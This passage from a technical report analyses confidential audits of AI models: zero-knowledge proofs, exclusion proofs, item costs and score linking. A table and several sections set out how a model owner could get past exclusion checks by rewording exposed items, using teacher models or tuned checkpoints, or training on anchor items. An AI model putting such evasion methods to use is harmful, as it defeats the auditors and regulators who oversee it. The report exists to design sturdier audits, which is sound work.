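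Alternatively, the owner can check for similarity inside the proof. In ZkAudit's copyright audit, a program extracts numerical features from each training image, and the owner proves that none of them is too close to the features of the copyright holder's image. This check has to process every training record, whereas a non-membership proof needs work for each exposed item. The audit cost $108 for 1,020 images. At the same price per record, 10 million records would cost about $1 million, although text may cost more or less than images.

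Someone also has to decide how closely a training claim can resemble an exposed one before it must be removed. Insurance claims resemble one another, so a strict threshold flags many unrelated ones. If it flags 0.1% of 10 million unrelated claims, the insurer has to remove 10,000 of them, which is a modest loss of training data. A looser threshold lets more reworded items through. An owner that knows the program and the threshold can also rewrite an exposed claim until it just passes.

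An auditor could make this harder by choosing the similarity program after the owner has committed to its data. An honest owner then couldn't filter its data with that program beforehand, so the rules would have to allow a few matches.

### Checkpoints and teacher models

Owners usually start training from a checkpoint, a saved set of weights from earlier training, and ZkAudit allows them to start from a public one. If that checkpoint has already learned the exposed items, a proof about the later training data won't reveal it.

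The same problem arises with a teacher model, whose outputs become training data for another model. The insurer could train a teacher on the exposed claims, have it decide a million other claims, and train the audited model on those decisions. None of the exposed claims would be in the committed data, so the exclusion proof has to cover the starting checkpoint and every model that wrote, labelled or selected the training data.

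Timestamps could make some of this checking unnecessary. If a checkpoint existed before the auditor revealed the items, and the items hadn't leaked, it can't have learned them. If the insurer committed to a set of claims before the audit and later proves that it trained on exactly that set, the auditor needs no similarity check for those records, because nobody could have paraphrased or translated items they hadn't seen. Only records added later would need checking. The insurer must use the whole earlier set or select from it by a rule fixed in advance. Otherwise, it could pick the old claims that would most help it pass the next audit.

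The following table sets out which checks would catch which methods. It follows from how the checks work, not from experiments, and assumes that the owner also supplies a valid proof of training:

| What the owner does | Exact non-membership proof | Similarity check | What else would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trains on exposed items as received | Catches it | Catches it | |
| Changes a name or adds a space | Misses it | Very likely catches it | Standard formatting, for spaces |
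| Rewords or translates the items | Misses it | Depends on the threshold | Data committed before exposure |
| Trains on synthetic claims based on the items | Misses it | Often misses it | Data committed before exposure |
| Uses a checkpoint or teacher trained on the items | Misses it | Misses it | Proofs or early timestamps for those models |
| Chooses clean records or seeds that raise its score on the items | Misses it | May catch records very close to the items | Fresh items |

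### Why exclusion doesn't replace fresh items

Exposed items can influence a model even if they were never in its training data. The insurer's staff can study the items and use what they learn to choose the training records, seed, settings or when to stop training. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues acknowledge that ZkAudit doesn't protect against manipulated data. Luck and colleagues' attack, described earlier, used honest training on carefully chosen records.

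Proving that the items were absent from the training data doesn't remove these forms of dependence, but drawing fresh items after the commitment removes them all. An exclusion proof is more useful when the certificate is meant to show that the owner kept a promise not to train on the items. It can also strengthen the evidence from an old test when the auditor can't get enough fresh items.

### Cheaper evidence

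An auditor could accept signed records of where the data came from. A hospital might sign each claim it supplies, and the insurer could keep a list of its sources. Akgül and colleagues commit to a list that includes each source, its licence and how the data were processed. Signatures make it harder to invent records, but they don't show that the insurer trained only on those records or that the records are accurate. Similarly, Allen and colleagues point out that a system can certify which website data came from but not whether the site is accurate.

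A sealed compartment in secure hardware could hash the training data as it loads them, run the training program, and sign a statement linking the data to the finished weights. This avoids most of the computation that a zero-knowledge proof requires. However, the auditor has to trust the hardware's manufacturer, and the program has to record everything that enters the compartment, including any starting checkpoint.

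A third option is to check a transcript of the training. The owner saves the model's weights at regular intervals, and the auditor reruns a random sample of those intervals to see whether the results match. This requires the auditor, or a third party that both sides trust, to see the data and weights. It can also miss brief cheating. If the insurer trained on exposed claims in only 1 of 100 intervals and the auditor reran 10, the auditor would have a 10% chance of rerunning that interval.

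### Proofs for frontier models

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a way to combine random checks with zero-knowledge proofs, so that they would work on the largest models without exposing the data or weights:

1. Before training, the developer commits to the training procedure, the dataset and the starting weights.
2. At every step, the developer's processors hash selected intermediate results. A device that the auditor has installed records hashes of the traffic between computers, which makes it hard to invent a training run that never took place.
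3. The auditor picks steps at random. The developer reruns them and proves that randomly chosen values follow from the committed procedure and match the recorded hashes.

They estimate that this would add about 2% to 10% to the cost of training a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B. Most of the extra cost comes from making the processors produce exactly the same result each time. They cite an earlier estimate that put the overhead of zero-knowledge proofs for training at a factor of about 500,000.

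Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months, compared with six to ten years for special verification chips. Their forecast depends on progress with 13 open problems. They consider the riskiest problem to be proving the backward pass for a model with at least a million parameters, which they say nobody has done. That claim conflicts with their own account of VeriLoRA and with the 10-million-parameter result by Abbaszadeh and colleagues. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues may mean a proof of the floating-point arithmetic that processors use, which their design requires and the earlier systems don't provide.

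Even if the system worked as planned, it would be better at verifying how much computation a developer used than at showing that 1,000 particular items were absent from the training data. The proposal is to check claims about the data's content by running a public classifier on a random sample of the dataset. If a dataset of 10 billion documents contained 1,000 exposed items, a sample of 100,000 documents would have only about a 1% chance of including any of them. To show that the items were absent, the developer would also need to provide non-membership proofs for the committed dataset.

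Those proofs wouldn't help if the developer used other data in steps that the auditor didn't check. If the developer trained on exposed items in 100 of a million steps and the auditor checked 1,000 steps, the chance of catching any of them would be about 10%. The first version also wouldn't cover reinforcement learning after the main training run, so a developer could train on the exposed items at that stage without invalidating the proofs.

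## What do fresh items cost over repeated audits, and do scores stay comparable?

With recent proof systems, fresh items can cost far more than proofs of the answers to them. An auditor that tests five owners every quarter on 10,000 items each needs 40,000 to 200,000 new items a year, depending on whether the owners share them. At $50 an item, that is $2 million to $10 million, while proving 200,000 short answers might cost under $2,000. Scores from different cycles are directly comparable if every test set is a random sample from the same population of items. If the population changes, the auditor has to link the scores, and items the owners have already seen work poorly for this.

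### How many items a year of audits uses

If every audit has its own set, the auditor needs

10,000 items × 4 audits a year × 5 owners = 200,000 items a year.

If all five owners commit to their models before a shared draw, one set serves the whole quarter and the total falls to 40,000. Either way, five tests give five chances of an unlucky sample. With a 2-point margin, the chance of at least one misleading result in a quarter is at most 0.33%, compared with 0.067% for a single audit. Bringing it back to 0.067% takes about 12,000 items per set instead of 10,000:

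| Schedule for five owners | Separate sets | Shared sets |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly, 10,000 items per set | 200,000 | 40,000 |
| Quarterly, with joint error control | about 240,000 | about 48,000 |
| Annual, 10,000 items per set | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| Annual, with joint error control | about 60,000 | about 12,000 |

An insurer that misses the shared deadline needs its own 10,000 items, which doubles the number the auditor uses that quarter.

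Luck and colleagues consider audits of 10,000 or 40,000 items feasible because datasets typically have tens or hundreds of thousands of records. That is reasonable for one audit, but a dataset of 200,000 records would last this auditor only a year with separate sets, or five years with shared ones.

Sharing doesn't reduce the number of proofs. Each owner still has to run its own model on 10,000 items every quarter, so the five owners together prove 200,000 answers a year whether or not they share.

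### What an item costs

In 2010, Lawrence Rudner, who worked on the GMAT business-school admissions test, estimated that developing one usable question for a high-stakes exam costs $1,500 to $2,500.

Expert-written AI benchmarks can be cheaper. Humanity's Last Exam, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released in 2025, offered $500,000 in prizes and has 2,500 questions. That is $200 per question, not counting the organisers' and reviewers' time or the co-authorship of the paper that contributors could also earn.

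Costs differ in an insurance audit because nobody has to write the claims, and the main expense is determining the right decision on each one. Suppose it costs $8 to collect a claim and remove personal details, and $20 for an assessor to judge it. Two assessors judge each claim, and a third settles disagreements. If each assessor is wrong on 5% of claims, independently of the others, the first two disagree on 9.5% of them. The average claim then needs about 2.1 judgments and costs about $50 in total, including collection. The final decision is wrong on about 0.7% of claims.

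Here is what a year of quarterly audits would cost at different prices per item. The first two prices are invented:

| Kind of item | Price | 40,000 items | 200,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated, lightly checked | $1 | $40,000 | $200,000 |
| Real claim, judged as above | $50 | $2 million | $10 million |
| Expert question, prize money only | $200 | $8 million | $40 million |
| Professional exam question | $2,000 | $80 million | $400 million |

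Few regulators could pay exam prices for items they use once. The auditor could save money with the method of Couteau and colleagues, in which the owner scores every item and the auditor checks a sample, 170 out of 10,000 in the earlier example. At $42 for the judgments on each claim, the auditor would pay about $7,000 instead of $420,000. The owner still has to judge all 10,000 claims. If five owners share a set, each has to do this, so the total cost of judging rises about fivefold.

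For fairness audits, the choice of measure can affect the total cost more than the price of a judgment does. With the margin used earlier, demographic parity requires about 10,400 claims from each of two groups and no judgments. At $8 a claim, the data cost about $166,000. Equality of opportunity counts only people who deserve approval. If 60% do, the auditor has to collect and judge about 17,300 claims from each group to find 10,400 deserving ones. At $50 each, those claims cost about $1.7 million, ten times as much.

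### What a proof costs

The time needed to prove an audit is roughly the time for one proof multiplied by the number of items. For the 250,000-parameter language model that South and colleagues tested in 2024, proving a single token for each of 10,000 items would have taken 322 days on one machine.

Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, review the systems that have appeared since. They warn that published times aren't directly comparable, because hardware, security levels and input lengths differ. One system they list, zkLLM (2024), took 803 seconds to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens.

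Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, describes FlashProve, an Anthropic system that proves answers from the largest model so far, Llama 4 Maverick. The model has 400.7 billion parameters and uses about 16 billion of them for each token. One H100 graphics processor handles a batch of 24 prompts of 1,024 tokens in 223 seconds, and each proof covers one token of output. That would suit the insurer's audit if a claim fits in the prompt and the model answers with one word.

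Sable, Solberg's own system, can prove a whole reply. It takes 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens of prompt and reply together, with a 32-billion-parameter model. These are the times for an audit of 10,000 items, working on one machine:

| System | Model size | What one run covers | Time for one run | Time for 10,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues, 2024 | 250,000 | 1 token of output | 2,781 s | 322 days |
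| zkLLM, 2024 | 13 billion | 2,048 tokens | 803 s | 93 days |
| zkLLMPoT, October 2026 | 13 billion | 512 tokens, main operations only | 131 s | 15 days |
| FlashProve, 2026 | 400.7 billion | 24 prompts, 1 token of output each | 223 s | 26 hours |
| Sable, November 2026 | 32 billion | 4,096 tokens, not zero-knowledge | 92.5 s | 11 days |
| Sable, November 2026 | 32 billion | 16,384 tokens, not zero-knowledge | 397.5 s | 46 days |

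If an H100 costs $3 an hour, FlashProve's 26 hours cost less than $80, and 20 such audits a year would cost about $1,550. However, an audit meant to reveal only the final score would need another proof to combine the answers. Each proof also takes up 18.8 MB, so 10,000 proofs need 188 GB of storage.

Long answers cost more to prove. Solberg puts a 16,384-token proof at 28 cents, so a year of audits in which the model reasons at length about every claim would cost about $55,000. An insurer also couldn't safely use Sable in its present form, because each proof reveals a little about the model's weights. Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs reveal enough to reconstruct all of them, so two audits of 10,000 separately proved items would expose the full set of weights. Sable is meant for models with public weights, and Luck and colleagues point out that an auditor can test those models without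 the zero-knowledge property.

Committing to each new version of a model takes time too. Liang and colleagues report 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters, or about half an hour for a 13-billion-parameter model. FlashProve takes 39 minutes for Llama 4 Maverick. The owner does this once per version, however many items the auditor sends. Putting several items into one proof reduces the proving time per item. Sable proves four 4,096-token sequences in 2.7 times the time it needs for one, because the sequences share the work on the weights.

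*Beyond Training* (September 2026), a review of ways to govern AI systems in use, still rated zero-knowledge proofs of inference as needing research before they could work for frontier models. FlashProve weakens that judgment more for short answers than for long ones.

Some published times are only estimates. *NanoZK* (2026) gives about two minutes for GPT-2 on 12 machines in parallel, projected from tests on much narrower networks. Zhang and colleagues, who developed FAIRZK, estimate that the customer-query method of Franzese and colleagues would take 343,000 seconds to check the fairness of a 62,000-parameter network with 7,600 proofs. That is 45 seconds per proof, whereas Franzese and colleagues report 9.7 seconds for a network almost 700 times as large. An auditor setting a budget should ask for a measurement on the model it will test.

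Hardware can be an obstacle too. *ZKTorch* (2025) covers a wide range of models, including image classifiers and the language model GPT-J, but its tests ran on a server with 4 TB of memory.

### What faulty items do to the budget

A wrong answer key can make a good model fail. Suppose a share e of the approve-or-deny decisions in the key are wrong, and the model's true error rate is a. If the two kinds of mistake are independent, the auditor measures

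a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e.

The first term counts the model's errors on correctly labelled items, and the second counts its right answers on wrongly labelled ones. With a = 5% and e = 2.2%, the measured error rate is about 7%, which is the acceptance limit in the earlier example with 10,000 items. A model that just meets the 5% target would then fail about half the time. Using three assessors, with 0.7% of decisions wrong, leaves some margin below the limit. With one assessor and 5% of decisions wrong, the measured error rate would be 9.5% and the model would almost certainly fail.

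Expert-made benchmarks have had far more faults than this. In June 2026, Epoch AI addressed errors in 42% of the problems in FrontierMath, a research-level mathematics benchmark. OpenAI's July estimate for SWE-bench Pro was about 30%. If an auditor must reject 30% of its draft items, it needs about 57,000 drafts to end up with 40,000 items.

Using items only once also leaves less time to find their faults. Faults in public benchmarks often emerge after many people have worked with the benchmarks for months. An auditor that replaces its items every quarter has to find the faults before the audit or resolve them soon afterwards.

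One way to find faulty items, as with generated items, is to examine any that every model gets wrong. But trying items out on a commercial model exposes them to the company that runs it, which may own one of the audited models. The auditor can use open-weight models on its own computers instead. These may be weaker than the audited models, so they will miss some faults in hard items.

The auditor can also correct the answer key after the audit. To keep this fair, the auditor should set the rules in advance and have reviewers examine disputed items without knowing which owner's model failed them. If the auditor reviews only the items that one owner complains about, that owner's score can only go up.

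### What computerised exams can teach

Exam boards have faced item theft for decades. In 1994, the test-preparation company Kaplan sent employees to take the new computerised GRE, a graduate-school admissions test, and memorise its questions. The test's owner, ETS, sued Kaplan and temporarily cut back computerised testing. In 2008, the GMAT's owner won a $2.35 million judgment against the operator of ScoreTop, a website where candidates had shared questions that were still in use, and cancelled 84 people's scores.

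Exam boards limit the damage by controlling exposure, the share of candidates who see a given question. This matters most in adaptive tests, where a computer picks each question to suit the candidate's level and would otherwise keep choosing the most informative ones. In a method that J. B. Sympson and Rebecca Hetter proposed in 1985, the computer sometimes skips the question it has picked and moves on to another. If the limit is 20% and the computer would pick a certain question for 60% of candidates, it shows that question only a third of the times it picks it.

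Boards also rotate pools of questions, so that what candidates remember from one month may not help their friends the next. They can build larger pools with automatic item generation, in which experts write a template and a program fills it in. In 2012, Mark Gierl, Hollis Lai and Simon Turner generated 1,248 surgery questions this way from a single model of the task. But as with the generators discussed earlier, someone who has learned the template may have an advantage on all its variants.

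These methods work because people forget. If each GRE candidate sees 50 questions and remembers five, it takes at least 400 candidates to reconstruct a pool of 2,000. A model owner receives all 10,000 items and can store them and train on every one. Rotation gives little protection against the owner, because an item reused after three years is as familiar as one reused after a month.

An exam question that costs $2,000 and is given to 10,000 candidates costs 20 cents per use. If an auditor spent the same on an item and showed it to five owners, it would cost $400 per use.

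Exam boards also try out new questions by mixing them, unscored, into live tests. They learn how hard each question is and use the good ones later. An auditor that did this in an ordinary confidential audit would expose each item before it counted towards a score. The auditor can still collect the same statistics, but only in the cycle when it scores the items.

### What it is worth to hide the items

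If the owner never sees the items, the auditor can reuse them within the limits described earlier. Suppose the auditor runs all 20 of the year's audits inside secure hardware and releases only a pass or a fail for each. By the earlier counting argument, about 27,300 hidden items would be enough for the whole year, compared with about 55,000 for visible shared sets with the same joint guarantee.

In return, each audit has to run all 27,300 items. At 1,000 tokens per item and the price that Schnabl and colleagues measured for an 8-billion-parameter model, 20 audits would cost about $32,000. The auditor would need about 27,700 fewer items, so the hardware saves money overall if an item costs more than about $1.15. At $50 an item, the auditor avoids spending almost $1.4 million on items. A larger model would cost more to run, but the computing cost would have to rise more than fortyfold to cancel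 that saving.

Secure multiparty computation and homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data, do not require trust in a hardware vendor. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) notes that both add significant overhead, and that communication between the parties causes much of it in multiparty computation. In the same example, a saving of $1.4 million spread over 546,000 runs of the model is about $2.50 per run. If hiding one item by these methods costs less than that, including any proof that the owner used the committed model, it is cheaper than buying fresh items.

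### Annual or quarterly audits

Illinois requires annual audits from 2028. If an auditor ran the tests described here annually, a shared draw for five owners would take about 12,000 items a year, or $600,000 at $50 each. The auditor could also put the quarterly supply of 40,000 items into one annual audit and cut the margin from 2 points to 1.

This saving reduces coverage. An owner that releases a new version every month would have one certified version and eleven uncertified ones each year. The auditor could require another audit after any major update, but would then have to reserve items for each owner that might need one.

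### When scores need no adjustment

If the auditor draws every set of items at random from the same population, it can compare scores directly. With 10,000 items in each set and an error rate of about 5%, the difference between two measured rates has a standard error of 0.31 percentage points, so a change of more than about 0.6 points is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

Real populations change. Suppose new treatments come onto the market and the score of the insurer's model falls from 95% to 93%. The new score still measures how well the model handles current claims, but the drop doesn't show whether the model has become worse, because the claims may have become harder.

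The test conditions also have to stay the same. Most proof systems for neural networks require the owner to convert the model to whole-number arithmetic, which can change its answers. Solberg reports that Qwen2.5-32B scores 83.2% on MMLU in its usual format and 81.8% in the format Sable uses. If an owner switched proof systems between audit cycles, the model's score could move by more than a point even if the original model and the items stayed the same.

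### Linking scores with anchor items

Exam boards separate a change in candidates from a change in questions by using anchor items, which appear in more than one version of the test. Item response theory, a family of statistical models for test results, provides the arithmetic. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, the chance of a right answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)),

where θ is the test-taker's ability and b is the item's difficulty. Only the difference matters, and it can be recovered from the score:

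θ − b = ln(P / (1 − P)).

Suppose for simplicity that every anchor has difficulty b = 0 and that the new items are all equally difficult. In the first cycle, model 1 gets 80% of the anchors right, so its ability is ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. In the second, model 2 gets 88% of the anchors and 82% of the new items right, so its ability is ln(0.88/0.12) = 1.99 and the difficulty of the new items is 1.99 − ln(0.82/0.18) = 0.48. Because the new items are harder, the rise from 80% to 82% understates the improvement, which is from 80% to 88% on the old scale.

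This works only if the anchors are equally fresh in both cycles. Now suppose model 2 is no better than model 1 and the new items are no harder than the anchors, but the owner has trained on the anchors, and the model now gets half of those it would have missed right:

| | Anchors still fresh | Owner trained on anchors |
|---|---|---|
| Model 2's score on anchors | 80% | 90% |
| Model 2's score on new items | 80% | 80% |
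| Estimated difficulty of new items | 0 | 0.81 |
| Model 2's score on the old scale | 80% | 90% |

The link counts the memorised answers as ability, so the model's score of only 80% on the new items makes those items look hard. Adjusting for that difficulty gives the owner 10 extra points on the old scale, even though the model's score on the new items was already accurate.

The mistake can also inflate other owners' scores. If the auditor applies the same difficulty estimate to a rival that has never seen the anchors, a score of 80% on the new items again becomes 90% on the old scale. A rival could then pass even though its true score is below the limit.

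Exam boards look for anchor items that have suddenly become easier than the rest and remove them. This helps when a few have leaked. In a confidential audit, the model's owner has seen every anchor item, so they may all become easier together and none would stand out.

Item response theory also needs many test-takers to estimate the difficulty of individual items. Exam boards have hundreds or thousands, but this auditor has five models, so it can estimate the average difficulty of a large set of items but not the difficulty of each one.

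### Linking scores with old models

The auditor can avoid exposed anchors by retesting the old model instead of reusing old items. In the second cycle, the owner proves the scores of both model 1 and model 2 on the new set. Model 1 can't have trained on these items, because the auditor drew them after the owner committed to the model. If model 1 got 95% in the first cycle and gets 92% now, the new items are probably harder for it. If model 2 gets 94% on the same items, it is 2 points better than model 1 on current claims, although its score is lower than model 1's original score.

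This comparison is also more precise, because both models answer the same items. If one model is right and the other wrong on 6% of 10,000 items, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about 0.24 percentage points. The auditor needs no extra items, but the owner has to keep the old weights and prove another 10,000 answers, which would cost less than $80 at FlashProve's speed.

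If the auditor compares each model only with the one before it, the errors add up, and after four steps the standard error is about 0.5 points. Proving the first model's score again in every cycle prevents this, but that model's knowledge will become outdated as policies and treatments change. A growing gap would then be partly due to the newer models' more recent training data.

The auditor can put several owners' scores on one scale by running a fixed group of open-weight models on every new set of items. It can run them on its own computers, without a proof. Because their weights never change, a 3-point fall in their average score means the items have become harder for them. Different items may be hard for the owners' models, so this link is less reliable than rerunning each owner's own model.
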